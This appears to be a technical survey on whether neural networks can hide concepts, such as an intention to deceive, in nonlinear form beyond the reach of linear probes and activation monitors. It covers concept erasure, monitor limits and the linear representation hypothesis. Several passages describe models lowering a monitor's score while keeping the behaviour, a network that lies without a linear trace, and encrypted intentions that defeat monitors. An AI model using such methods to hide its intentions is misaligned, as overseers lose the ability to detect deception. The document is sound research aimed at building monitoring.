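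Quirke and Belrose used prequential description length to measure how hard the images were to learn. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the images and identical untrained networks, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in batches, and after each batch both sides train their networks on all the labels sent so far. The better the networks predict the next batch, the fewer bits it takes to send. A label takes 3.3 bits if the network gives it a probability of 10%, and 0.15 bits if the network gives it 90%.

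*Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* defines description length as the cumulative log-loss from predicting each next example. It equals the area under the curve of loss on new images against the number of training images. Two networks can reach the same final loss but have different description lengths if one needed more examples to get there.

The table gives the description lengths for CIFAR-10. The last column is for a stronger edit, QLEACE, which makes the classes' covariance matrices equal as well as their means.

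| Network | Original images | Equal means (LEACE) | Equal means and covariances (QLEACE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP (fully connected layers) | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet (early convolutional network) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (modern convolutional network) | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 (transformer for images) | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |

LEACE lengthened the description by 19% for the MLP, 17% for LeNet, 10% for Swin and 2% for ConvNeXt. The ConvNeXt difference is no larger than the variation between runs. The researchers measured these figures on images after rescaling every pixel to the same mean and variance, which noticeably reduced the effect of linear erasure on the MLP.

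Making the networks larger didn't eliminate the slowdown. Beyond roughly 500 to 1,000 neurons per layer, extra width didn't shorten the description of either the original or the edited images. Quirke and Belrose take this to suggest that even an infinitely wide network would learn more slowly without linear information.

The experiment shows how hard it is for a network to read a nonlinear code already in its input. It doesn't show that a network would learn to produce such a code itself. These classifiers end in a linear step, so training pushed them to convert class information into linear form as they processed the image.

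### Why quadratic erasure backfired

QLEACE made learning much harder for the two simpler networks, but ConvNeXt's description length fell to a third of its original value. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. It happens because QLEACE transforms each class differently, so a network can identify the class from the transformation.

For example, suppose a single pixel is white (1) in half of the images of class A and a quarter of those of class B, and black (0) otherwise. If the classes are equally common, the best guess from this pixel is right 62.5% of the time. If we then shift and rescale each class separately so that both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the pixel becomes −1 or 1 in class A and −0.58 or 1.73 in class B. No linear or quadratic classifier can now achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess, but the pixel's exact value always identifies the class.

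Real images have thousands of pixel values, all within a fixed range, so the images lie inside a high-dimensional box. QLEACE stretches and tilts this box differently for each class, and a sufficiently expressive network can learn to recognise the shapes. Early in training, ConvNeXt and Swin had a higher loss with QLEACE than with any other edit. After about 16 passes through the data they learned to do so, and their loss dropped sharply, ending below the loss on unedited images. LEACE can't backfire this way because it applies the same transformation to every image.

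QLEACE is a poor tool for removing information because it backfires, but the backfiring is good evidence that training can find nonlinear codes. After a long period in which the networks seemed to be failing, gradient descent found a code that no linear or quadratic classifier could read.

### Simple statistics come first

The slow start fits a wider pattern called the distributional simplicity bias. Networks first learn to use differences between class means, then differences in covariance, and only later more complex statistics.

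The equal-means theorem suggests one reason training might favor linear codes. If the class means differ, a linear probe's first training step reduces the loss. If they are equal, the gradient is zero, and progress depends on feature combinations the network hasn't yet learned to form.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, showed that networks rely on simple statistics early in training and come to depend on more complex features later. When they edited images of one class so that the images' simple statistics matched those of another, networks early in training classified the edited images as the second class. They also tested networks on synthetic images that shared only the simple statistics of real ones. Networks classified these well early in training but later lost the ability.

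Other researchers have found the same order with different methods. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) treats images as sums of waves. The waves' amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and their phases carry the more complex structure. Networks learned to use the amplitudes before the phases. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) found a similar bias in networks that generate images by removing noise.

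For language models, the simple statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and other short sequences. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, these frequencies correspond to the means, covariances and higher moments of the vectors that represent the tokens. Language models capture these statistics well early in training and learn more complex structure later.

*Position* (2026) questions where the bias comes from. Networks may learn whatever patterns occur most often, and natural data may be full of patterns that simple statistics describe. If so, experience with ordinary images and text is a weaker guide to concepts that the training data encodes in a more complicated way, and an intention could be one of them.

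Fel and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath that gives a rough idea of how quickly patterns become harder to learn as their degree rises. For Gaussian inputs with d dimensions, training stays on an initial plateau for on the order of d^(k−1) steps, where k is the degree of the simplest useful pattern. A linear pattern has degree 1, and a product of two features has degree 2. With 1,000 dimensions, the plateau lasts on the order of 1,000 steps for a product of two features and a million for a product of three.

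For the product of 100 signs, the same formula gives 10^297 steps. The theorem doesn't strictly cover that network, and later work found that training goes faster when complex patterns build on simpler ones the network has already learned. But without simpler patterns to build on, ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a network whose lies depend on 100 signs at once. A code built from two or three features is a more realistic concern.

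### Erasing a feature while the network trains

A network can also learn its own nonlinear code, as Fel and colleagues' small network did when they erased a feature often enough during training. The network had one nonlinear block before the edit and another after it, and access to the feature made its task easier.

When the researchers erased the feature once and left the edit fixed, the linear representation came back, as it did when they refitted the edit only rarely. A new linear probe could soon read the feature perfectly, and the network was as accurate as before the erasure.

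The rebuilt representation grew along the direction that the output step already used to read the other features, because weights that could carry the information were already there. Erasing it again therefore removed some of those other features too. In five runs with a fixed edit, this cut accuracy to between 0.42 and 0.56, below the 0.608 that a network with no access to the feature could have reached.

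In five runs with frequent refitting, the network kept using the feature through a nonlinear code. Its accuracy just after a fresh erasure settled between 0.788 and 0.790, compared with a best possible accuracy of 0.792. The boundary between rare and frequent refitting isn't sharp. The interval used in these five runs had led to a linear rebuild in an earlier single run, but here it led to a nonlinear code every time, after several hundred steps.

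The nonlinear code is present before training, because whenever a ReLU unit reads two features together, its output contains something like their product. In a network with random weights, a small neural network trained as a probe explained 94 to 95% of the feature's variance after the erasure, while a linear probe explained none. Training under repeated erasure made this weak signal about three times as strong, and the next block learned to read it.

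The linear form returns faster because the nonlinear route needs two changes at once. Strengthening the nonlinear code doesn't reduce the error until a later block can read it, and learning to read it helps little while the code is weak. The linear route doesn't have this delay. This may also explain why a network under no pressure would tend towards linear codes. When the researchers left the edit fixed, the nonlinear trace shrank as the linear one returned.

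### Why a linear output can't use the code

Fel and colleagues repeated the experiment without the block after the edit, so that a linear step read the edited activation directly. The network could no longer work around the erasure, and its accuracy fell to chance. A small neural network could still explain 93% of the feature's variance, so the feature hadn't disappeared.

The reason lies in the covariance. Write h for the edited activation, z for the erased feature, and w·h for the output score. The edit makes every coordinate of h uncorrelated with z, so:

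Cov(w·h, z) = w·Cov(h, z) = 0

This holds for any weights w. The correct answer does covary with z, so part of the network's error depends on z, and no choice of w can reduce that part. Gradient descent therefore doesn't favor strengthening a nonlinear code for z.

A nonlinear block can recover a feature z from an activation that has zero covariance with z. Let z and another feature c be independent signs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let the activation contain c and the code k = zc. The covariance of k with z is the average of z²c = c, which is zero. Because k equals z when c = +1 and −z when c = −1, a linear output that depends on k is pushed the wrong way as often as the right way. But a block that takes both k and c as input can multiply them to get kc = zc² = z, and the output can then use z as before.

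The network with only a linear step did worse than one that had learned to ignore z, because erasing each rebuilt encoding also removed part of the other features.

The covariance argument applies to a single score. A language model picks from thousands of tokens, each with its own score, and in the four-quadrant example the token with the highest score revealed the concept even though none of the scores covaried with it. Nonlinear codes are therefore less useful at a language model's last layer, but the argument doesn't rule them out.

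### Do language models move concepts into nonlinear codes?

Models trained against an activation monitor have sometimes lowered its score while keeping the behaviour it was meant to detect. That alone doesn't show that they used a nonlinear code, because a linear code in a new direction can also evade a probe trained on the old direction.

Where researchers have checked, linear probes could mostly still read the information after training. Fel and colleagues trained two language models to give fewer harmful answers, using a probe's score as a penalty. After a long training run with one of them, Mistral-7B, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87. A small neural network used as a probe scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the linear probes, about the same gain as on a model trained without the penalty.

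*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) also found that the property trained against stayed linearly readable when the probes were kept updated. This is compatible with the small network's result, where frequent refitting led to a nonlinear code, because the two setups differed. The small network's task rewarded it for using the erased feature, and the edit removed every linear trace of that feature. The language models could lower their penalty by behaving better, and nothing removed the remaining linear information from their activations.

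Rewarding deception without also training the model against a probe didn't hide the truth either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a game in which Gemma-2-9B was rewarded for reporting a secret bit correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. After training, the model lied to the rival every time, yet linear probes trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs.

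The game was an easy case for a linear probe, though. The prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have read a copy of the input. The model also lied exactly when the prompt contained the word "rival", so a probe could predict the lie by detecting that word. In a version where the model had to infer the bit, none of the tested models deceived reliably, so the experiment can't show how a model would encode a lie about something it had inferred.

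### What a nonlinear code costs

How much erasure hurts a network's performance depends on whether the network can adapt and whether it has nonlinear layers left to decode the concept. The small network lost almost nothing when both were true. With only a linear step after the erasure, it fell to chance accuracy even though it kept training. Quirke and Belrose's image classifiers were an intermediate case. They could adapt and had many nonlinear layers, but they needed more examples and ended with a higher loss.

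None of these results shows how much performance a language model would lose if it were trained with concept scrubbing. LLaMA was scrubbed only after training, so it could not adapt during training. Belrose and colleagues proposed building scrubbing into training, and comparing a model trained that way with an ordinary one would measure the difference directly. Fel and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for the largest models and training runs.

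The small network's result may also understate how much accuracy a model would lose by hiding a concept from every linear probe. That network had to keep the feature nonlinear at only one point, and the next block could make it linear again. To keep the feature nonlinear at every layer, a language model would have to combine each decoding step with some other calculation, as the hand-built lying network did when it multiplied by the true answer first. How much accuracy a trained model would lose is unknown.

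## Would a nonlinear monitor close the gap?

If a model learned to keep an intention in nonlinear form, an overseer could replace the linear probe with a nonlinear monitor. This already works in some experiments. After Fel and colleagues erased the photograph's background from one layer of DINOv2, a small neural network still detected the background almost perfectly. But nonlinear monitors range from a classifier that squares one coordinate to a second language model, and one may use information that another can't.

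### Information depends on the reader

Shannon's mutual information measures how much an activation reveals about a concept to a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a version for readers with limited abilities. Choose a class V of predictors, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(Z) be the lowest average log loss that predictors in V can reach for a concept Z without seeing the activation X, and let H_V(Z | X) be the lowest they can reach when they see it. The V-information is the difference:

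I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

V-information measures how much information about a label the predictors in a family V can extract from the activations. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it is zero exactly when the activations are linearly guarded, because both hold exactly when every class has the same mean activation. For an activation made of two independent random signs, the V-information about their product is 0 bits for linear probes and 1 bit for a small neural network.

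Computation can't increase Shannon information, but it can increase V-information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, decrypting a message adds no Shannon information, since a reader with unlimited computing power could have decrypted it, but it makes the message far more useful to an ordinary reader. Similarly, a network layer can turn a nonlinear trace into a linear one, so a linear probe may fail at one layer and succeed at the next.

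### From equal means to equal moments

A polynomial monitor of degree N computes a weighted sum of products of up to N coordinates. Quirke and Belrose proved that no such monitor beats a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if all classes have the same moments up to degree N, which are the averages of these products. For N = 1 the moments are the class means, and for N = 2 they also determine the covariances.

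The result follows from the equal-means theorem, because a polynomial in the coordinates is a linear function of a longer list of the coordinates and all their products. The theorem applies to that longer list.

A polynomial monitor of higher degree can detect some concepts that a linear probe misses, but it still misses others. If a concept is the product of k random signs, both classes have the same moments up to degree k − 1, so the monitor needs degree k to detect it. The number of weights also grows very quickly with the degree. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe has 4,097 weights, including the constant, while a polynomial of degree 2 has about 8.4 million and one of degree 3 has about 11.5 billion. A neural network doesn't need a separate weight for every product of coordinates, but it still has to learn from examples which products matter.

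### Why an expressive monitor should find something

*LEACE* gives the argument for nonlinear monitors. If a concept affects a model's output, the activations must contain information about it, because the later layers have no other input. If a class of monitors can compute whatever those layers compute and then apply a simple classifier to the result, at least one monitor in the class predicts the concept better than a constant guess. That monitor runs a copy of the later layers on the activations and predicts the concept from their output. This removes the advantage that the later layers have over a linear probe.

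This guarantee is limited, because the monitor might do only slightly better than a constant guess. A copy of the later layers produces what the model is about to write. The overseer could learn that by waiting, and would still need the true answer to recognise a lie.

The hand-built network lies without ever representing the lie linearly, and copying its layers wouldn't help a nonlinear monitor detect the lie. The network's answer alone doesn't show whether it is lying, and the network never computes the product of signs that would. In the version with 100 signs, a monitor placed after the first block would have to read several layers together, however expressive it was.

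### A monitor can exist without anyone being able to find it

An overseer has to train a monitor on labelled examples. Xu and colleagues proved a limit on how far an estimate of V-information from N examples can be from the true value. With probability at least 1 − 2δ:

error ≤ 4R_N + 2B√(2 log(1/δ)/N)

B is a bound on the size of the log loss. R_N, the Rademacher complexity, measures how closely predictors in V can fit random noise on N examples. The second term shrinks as the number of examples grows, but the first is larger for more expressive classes. An expressive monitor therefore usually needs more examples before good performance in training is strong evidence of good performance on new data. This is a problem for rare intentions, which have few examples.

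Training can also fail to find a suitable monitor when one exists. Gradient descent is as unlikely to learn the product of 100 signs when training a monitor as when training the model.

*LEACE*, by Belrose and colleagues, mentions an extreme case in which an activation encodes a concept cryptographically. Under standard assumptions about computation, nobody could feasibly decode it without the key. The activation would contain full Shannon information about the concept but almost no V-information for any monitor anyone could train in practice. Belrose and colleagues use this case to explain why they doubt that general nonlinear erasure is feasible, since removing a concept is probably at least as hard as finding it.

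A model can act on an encrypted intention, though, only if its later layers contain the key in some form. An overseer with the model's weights can run those layers and look for the intention after the model decrypts it. Encryption would defeat a monitor trained on the earlier layer, but it would hide the intention throughout the network only if the model never decrypted it separately from other information.

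### What nonlinear monitors recover in practice

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tested how much nonlinear information remains after linear erasure in 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. At the middle layer of each model, they used LEACE to erase three concepts: the gender of the person in a biography, the safety of a response, and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. They then trained a small neural network to predict each concept from the edited activations of 7,200 examples and tested it on 2,400 others.

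On average, the network was 18 to 19 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common label. It trained on the same examples the researchers used to calculate the edit. LEACE leaves no linear information in those examples, so the network must have learned from nonlinear information.

After linear erasure, a nonlinear monitor had much less left to find for sycophancy, the concept closest to an intention, than for gender. Avitan and colleagues report that linear erasure was already enough for sycophancy, but LEACE alone can't always have reduced the network to chance. It brought the network within half a percentage point of chance in only 5 of the 39 combinations of model and concept, so it must have missed that mark in at least 8 of the 13 for sycophancy.

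A nonlinear monitor can also detect traces too faint to be reliable. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress 16 features into four dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature appeared independently in 10% of inputs. They then trained the networks to stop reconstructing one feature, B, while letting the compression stage adapt.

After the training, B's contribution to the compressed activation was about a hundredth of its original size. The AUROC of a linear probe for B fell from 0.867 to 0.511, almost chance. The AUROC of a nonlinear probe made of decision trees, which classify an activation by comparing its coordinates with thresholds, fell only from 0.931 to 0.722. But when the researchers added random noise at 10% of the activations' original typical size, the tree probe's AUROC fell to 0.502. Before the training, the same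 noise lowered it only to 0.915.

The tree probe may have relied on the absence of noise. In about a fifth of inputs, none of the other 15 features is present, so the activation is exactly zero unless B is present. A tree can detect even a tiny departure from zero. Detecting these departures would by itself give an AUROC of about 0.68, but any appreciable noise would hide them. A signal this weak would be a poor basis for a monitor, and the network might not be able to use it either.

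B lost its linear trace in this experiment without an eraser. Training only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on B's output, weakened B almost as much as training with that penalty. B was independent of the other features, so it couldn't help reconstruct them, but it interfered with them in the four dimensions they shared. A linear trace can therefore disappear just because it interferes with other tasks.

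### Erasing nonlinear information

Another way to test nonlinear monitors is to see whether an edit can defeat them too. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt that used kernels. A kernel lets a linear classifier use many features calculated from the activation, such as products of coordinates, without listing them all. The researchers removed gender from the kernel's features of GloVe word vectors, then trained a neural network to turn the result back into ordinary word vectors.

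The erasure worked against classifiers that used the same kernel, but not against others. Before the edit, classifiers predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel averaged 59%, but one with a polynomial kernel with different settings reached 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the researchers had used for the erasure. Combining several kernels didn't help. An edit that defeats one nonlinear monitor may therefore do almost nothing against another.

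*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* presents LEOPARD, which searches for a projection that makes the difference between the classes' distributions small. It measures this difference with a kernel that responds to all moments. LEOPARD alone tended to leave some linear information behind, so applying LEACE first gave better results.

The table shows their results for gender in BERT's activations on short biographies, alongside those of two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM. Neural networks predicted both gender and occupation from the edited activations.

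| Erasure | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on occupation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

LEOPARD hid gender almost completely, but it also removed much of the information about occupation. Accuracy on occupation fell by 14.5 percentage points when LEOPARD kept 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions. When Belrose and colleagues erased only the linear information about gender from similar activations, accuracy fell by 2 points.

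Avitan and colleagues reduced this cost with their own method, MANCE:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept from the activations.
2. For each activation, find the direction in which a small change would most affect the network's prediction.
3. Keep only the part of this direction along which nearby unedited activations also vary, and reduce the activation's component along it.
4. Repeat, training a new network every eight rounds.

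The third step keeps edited activations similar to those the model produces naturally. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the two directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. To measure the damage, the researchers tracked how well a probe could still predict a related property, such as profession when they erased gender.

When accuracy on the related property could fall by at most 1 point, MANCE++ met the limit in 33 of the 39 combinations of model and concept. A new neural network was then on average 1.6 points better than guessing the more common label. With a limit of 3 points, MANCE++ met it in 37 combinations, and the network did no better than guessing on average. After erasure with a version that took steps of similar size in any direction, the network was still 6 to 10 points better than guessing.

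So the first step of the argument from erasure also holds, at least approximately, for monitors that are small neural networks. An edit at one layer can remove nearly everything such a monitor finds about a concept while leaving other information mostly intact. But Avitan and colleagues tested the edited activations with the same kind of network that guided the erasure, and the kernel results show why a different kind might still detect the concept. They also measured only what probes could read, so they didn't test what the language models would do with the edited activations. The closer a monitor is to the later layers in expressive power, the harder it is for a model to use a concept that the monitor can't detect.

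In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) looked for conditions under which no monitor could detect the concept. They trained an encoder network to turn an activation into a code, and a decoder network to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept's label. They also penalised any statistical dependence between the code and the concept. Because the decoder gets the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it.

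If the code is independent of the concept, no monitor can recover the concept from it. If the decoder also rebuilds every activation perfectly, the code has kept all the other information. The proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept. Gender and profession violate this assumption, since knowing that someone is a nurse helps predict their gender. In a simulation, small violations caused only small losses.

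Training doesn't guarantee either condition, because it uses a finite sample and may not find the best solution. Simai and colleagues report that their method balances hiding gender and preserving profession better than earlier methods did on the biographies.

Their method could also help test whether a model's behaviour depends on a concept. An experimenter could decode every code with the same label, as if every biography were about a woman. If the code is independent of gender, the resulting activations are too. Since they have the same form as the originals, the experimenter could run the model's remaining layers on them and see whether its behaviour changes.

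### When the probe computes the concept itself

If a nonlinear monitor can detect a concept from an activation, the activation contains information about that concept, but the model may not combine that information. Suppose an activation linearly encodes whether a prompt mentions money and whether the user is anonymous. A neural network monitor can learn to detect when exactly one of these is true, even if the model never combines them.

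A monitor that works out for itself that an answer will be deceptive can still be a useful alarm if it is accurate on new prompts. But it may depend on a coincidence in its training data, or detect false statements and so flag honest mistakes as lies.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "the" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

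| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on parts of speech but by more than 21 points on random tags. Its small advantage on the real task may therefore come from its greater ability to memorise. Reducing it to 10 hidden units barely lowered its part-of-speech accuracy and made it much more selective.

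*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving each word a single tag, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation, so a probe's performance on it may be weak evidence of how the probe handles the real task.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a test in which a language model served as the probe. It reached 74.48% on random tags, about 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the researchers' other tests suggested that it was the most selective. They questioned the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe. An activation usually identifies the word, which is all the information the random-tag task needs from it.

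A language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations could be a much more expressive monitor than the small networks above. To test whether it can read nonlinear traces of a concept, an experimenter could give the monitor activations from which LEACE has removed the concept and compare its answers on new prompts with a linear probe's. The experiment would also need a control, such as having the monitor answer the same questions without the activations, because a language model can guess a lot from context.

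Controls can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to the correct answer. Copying activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes at the main layers had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for the Llama model and 0.263 for the Qwen model. For a deception probe, an experimenter could similarly shuffle labels among prompts on the same topic.

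### Answers that simpler methods miss

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used a control of this kind to study function vectors. A function vector is the average activation on prompts that contain worked examples of a task, minus the average on prompts without examples. Adding it to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without examples. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, on each of six language models.

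In 10 combinations, the function vector worked but the logit lens didn't find the answer at any layer. The logit lens applies a model's final step to activations from earlier layers to see which words they would predict. It counted as failing if the correct answer was among its top ten tokens in at most 10% of cases.

Nadaf then trained neural networks with 1,024 hidden units to predict the answer, along with a control network for each, trained on shuffled answers. The networks did clearly better than their controls in 5 of the 10 combinations. The clearest case was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B on the task of giving a word's first letter. The logit lens had the correct letter in its top ten 8.1% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the neural network and 34.6% for its control.

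In the other five combinations, the networks didn't clearly beat their controls, and Nadaf describes these answers as invisible to every method in the study. For the colours of objects, the control networks had the correct answer in their top ten 88 to 99% of the time, because there are so few common colours that a list of ten usually includes the right one. Without that comparison, the neural networks' 82 to 88% across all six models would have looked like a success.

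This also weakens the evidence that five answers were invisible. Three of the five concern object colours, where the controls did so well that a real network had almost no room to do better. The test couldn't have shown that those activations contained the answer, even if they did.

The five answers that the neural networks recovered may not be encoded nonlinearly, either. The logit lens uses fixed weights, so a trained linear probe might find an answer that it misses. Nadaf also tried a version of the lens that first rescales and shifts each coordinate, but it can't combine coordinates as a trained probe can. In addition, Nadaf counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, but tested the logit lens only on whether the answer's first token came next.

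The neural networks also read activations from runs without the function vector, when the model may not have computed the answer yet. To test whether a model was acting on nonlinear information, an experimenter would need to train linear probes and neural networks on the runs in which the function vector works, with a control for each.

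## What do erasure results show about the linear representation hypothesis?

Linear probes would be a safe basis for monitoring if networks represented every concept as a direction in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis says that they do, but researchers mean different things by it. Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separated a strong form from a weak one, and Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, define them as follows:

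- Strong form: linear directions represent all the features that neural networks use.
- Weak form: linear directions represent some of them.

A feature is any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure or change inside the network. A single feature without a linear direction would refute the strong form of the hypothesis, which says that every feature has one. The weak form, which says that some features do, is very hard to refute because its defenders can reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing one feature at a time and stating the model, layer, feature and data.

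A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the feature is defined. Researchers trained linear probes on a network that had learned from records of Othello games. Probes for whether a disc was black or white were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours", meaning whether it belonged to the player about to move, reached 99%.

A disc's colour depends on whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is and on which player that is, so it works like the product of two signs. An experimenter who tried to erase "black or white" would find little to remove, see the network play as before, and might wrongly conclude that it represented the board nonlinearly. The experimenter could catch this mistake by fitting separate probes for black's turns and white's turns.

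### Storing a feature and reading it

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) divides the hypothesis into two claims. One claim, linear representation, is that the model stores features in an activation as a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Linear accessibility means that for each feature i, some linear probe bᵢ gives a score bᵢ·x that is always within a small error ε of zᵢ. Storing the features in x doesn't guarantee that they can be read this accurately, because every other feature j adds zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) to the score, and these contributions can add up.

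Suppose a network has m possible features, at most k of which are present at once. The number of neurons it needs depends on how it reads them:

- With nonlinear decoding, a number on the order of k log(m/k) is enough.
- With linear decoding, it needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), and k² log m is enough.

The k² appears because up to k unwanted contributions can add up, so each has to be smaller than about ε/k. Fitting m vectors with overlaps that small takes on the order of (k/ε)² log m dimensions. If ten times as many features are present at once, nonlinear decoding needs roughly ten times as many neurons, and linear decoding close to a hundred times as many. Adding a constant and a ReLU to the linear probe barely helps, since neither can reverse the probe's ranking of two activations.

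These figures are for the worst case, where every probe must be accurate for every combination of up to k features. A probe that only has to work on typical text might need fewer.

Crowding can make a linear probe inaccurate, but it rarely makes one useless. If feature 1 is uncorrelated with the others, the formula for x gives:

Cov(x, z₁) = Var(z₁)a₁

If a network stores a feature as a direction, its mean activations with and without the feature differ, unless correlations with other features happen to cancel the difference exactly. By the equal-means theorem, some linear probe can then detect the feature better than a constant guess. LEACE removes this linear trace, so a feature that survives LEACE must survive in a form other than a direction.

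### Why networks might favour directions

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives two reasons to expect linear features. Networks consist largely of affine maps, which can move or combine directions with little distortion. Many networks also rescale their activations repeatedly, which changes an activation's length but mostly preserves its direction.

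Another reason is that the next layer can use a linear feature immediately. A neuron applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can respond to a direction in one step. A feature in another form takes extra computation to use, which also makes it slower to learn, as the experiments on simplicity bias found.

There is also a mathematical argument that the softmax and the usual training loss encourage linear structure in the last layer. Lee and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't cover earlier layers, although experiments tend to find the clearest linear features in the middle of a network. They consider this mismatch an open problem.

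Training data may also affect whether a model represents something linearly. In one study, a linear map could turn a model's activation for a country into its activation for the country's capital, but no such map worked for companies and their chief executives. The relations for which a map worked were those whose words often occurred together in the training data. If that frequency is the cause, researchers can't assume that a model will represent a rare intention as linearly as a common fact, though this study tested only relations between words.

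### Days of the week on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known challenge to the idea that a model represents each concept as a single direction. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, as do those for the months.

They then tested whether models use the circle to answer questions such as "What day comes two days after Monday?" They moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

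However, not every model uses the circle to do the arithmetic. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. Later layers may use the circle to identify the month in the question, while the addition uses a different representation.

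Engels and colleagues call the circle linear in one sense, because it lies in a plane in activation space, and nonlinear in another, because no single direction captures it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, also regard a two-dimensional code as compatible with linearity. They describe the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in whether they treat a feature as a shift between activations, a property that a probe can read, a term in a sum, or a subspace.

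A linear probe can recover much of the information in a circular code. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), the other six days average (−1/6, 0), so Monday's mean differs from theirs. A probe that scores activations by the first coordinate gives Monday 1, Tuesday and Sunday 0.62, and the other days less, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from all the other days.

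A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so a linear probe can separate any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend, from the rest. It can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days without errors.

If the twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle, the odd-numbered months and the even-numbered months both average to the centre. A linear probe on the two coordinates therefore can't achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess when predicting whether a month is odd or even, though a small neural network could learn the alternating pattern. The circle encodes "odd-numbered month" nonlinearly, even though it encodes "January" linearly.

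Linear erasure can remove information about the day of the week even when the days are arranged in a circle. If each day is a single point, giving all seven the same mean moves them to the same place, so they can no longer be told apart.

### Codes that use distance or scale

The weekday circle may also contain a code that is harder for linear probes to read. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the circle behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. Moving an activation up to halfway towards the next day changed Llama-3.1-8B's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move off the ring, along a direction for early or late, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

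They also gave the model prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." Uncertainty moved activations towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. When the two days were equally likely, the activations' average distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller than when the prompt specified one day.

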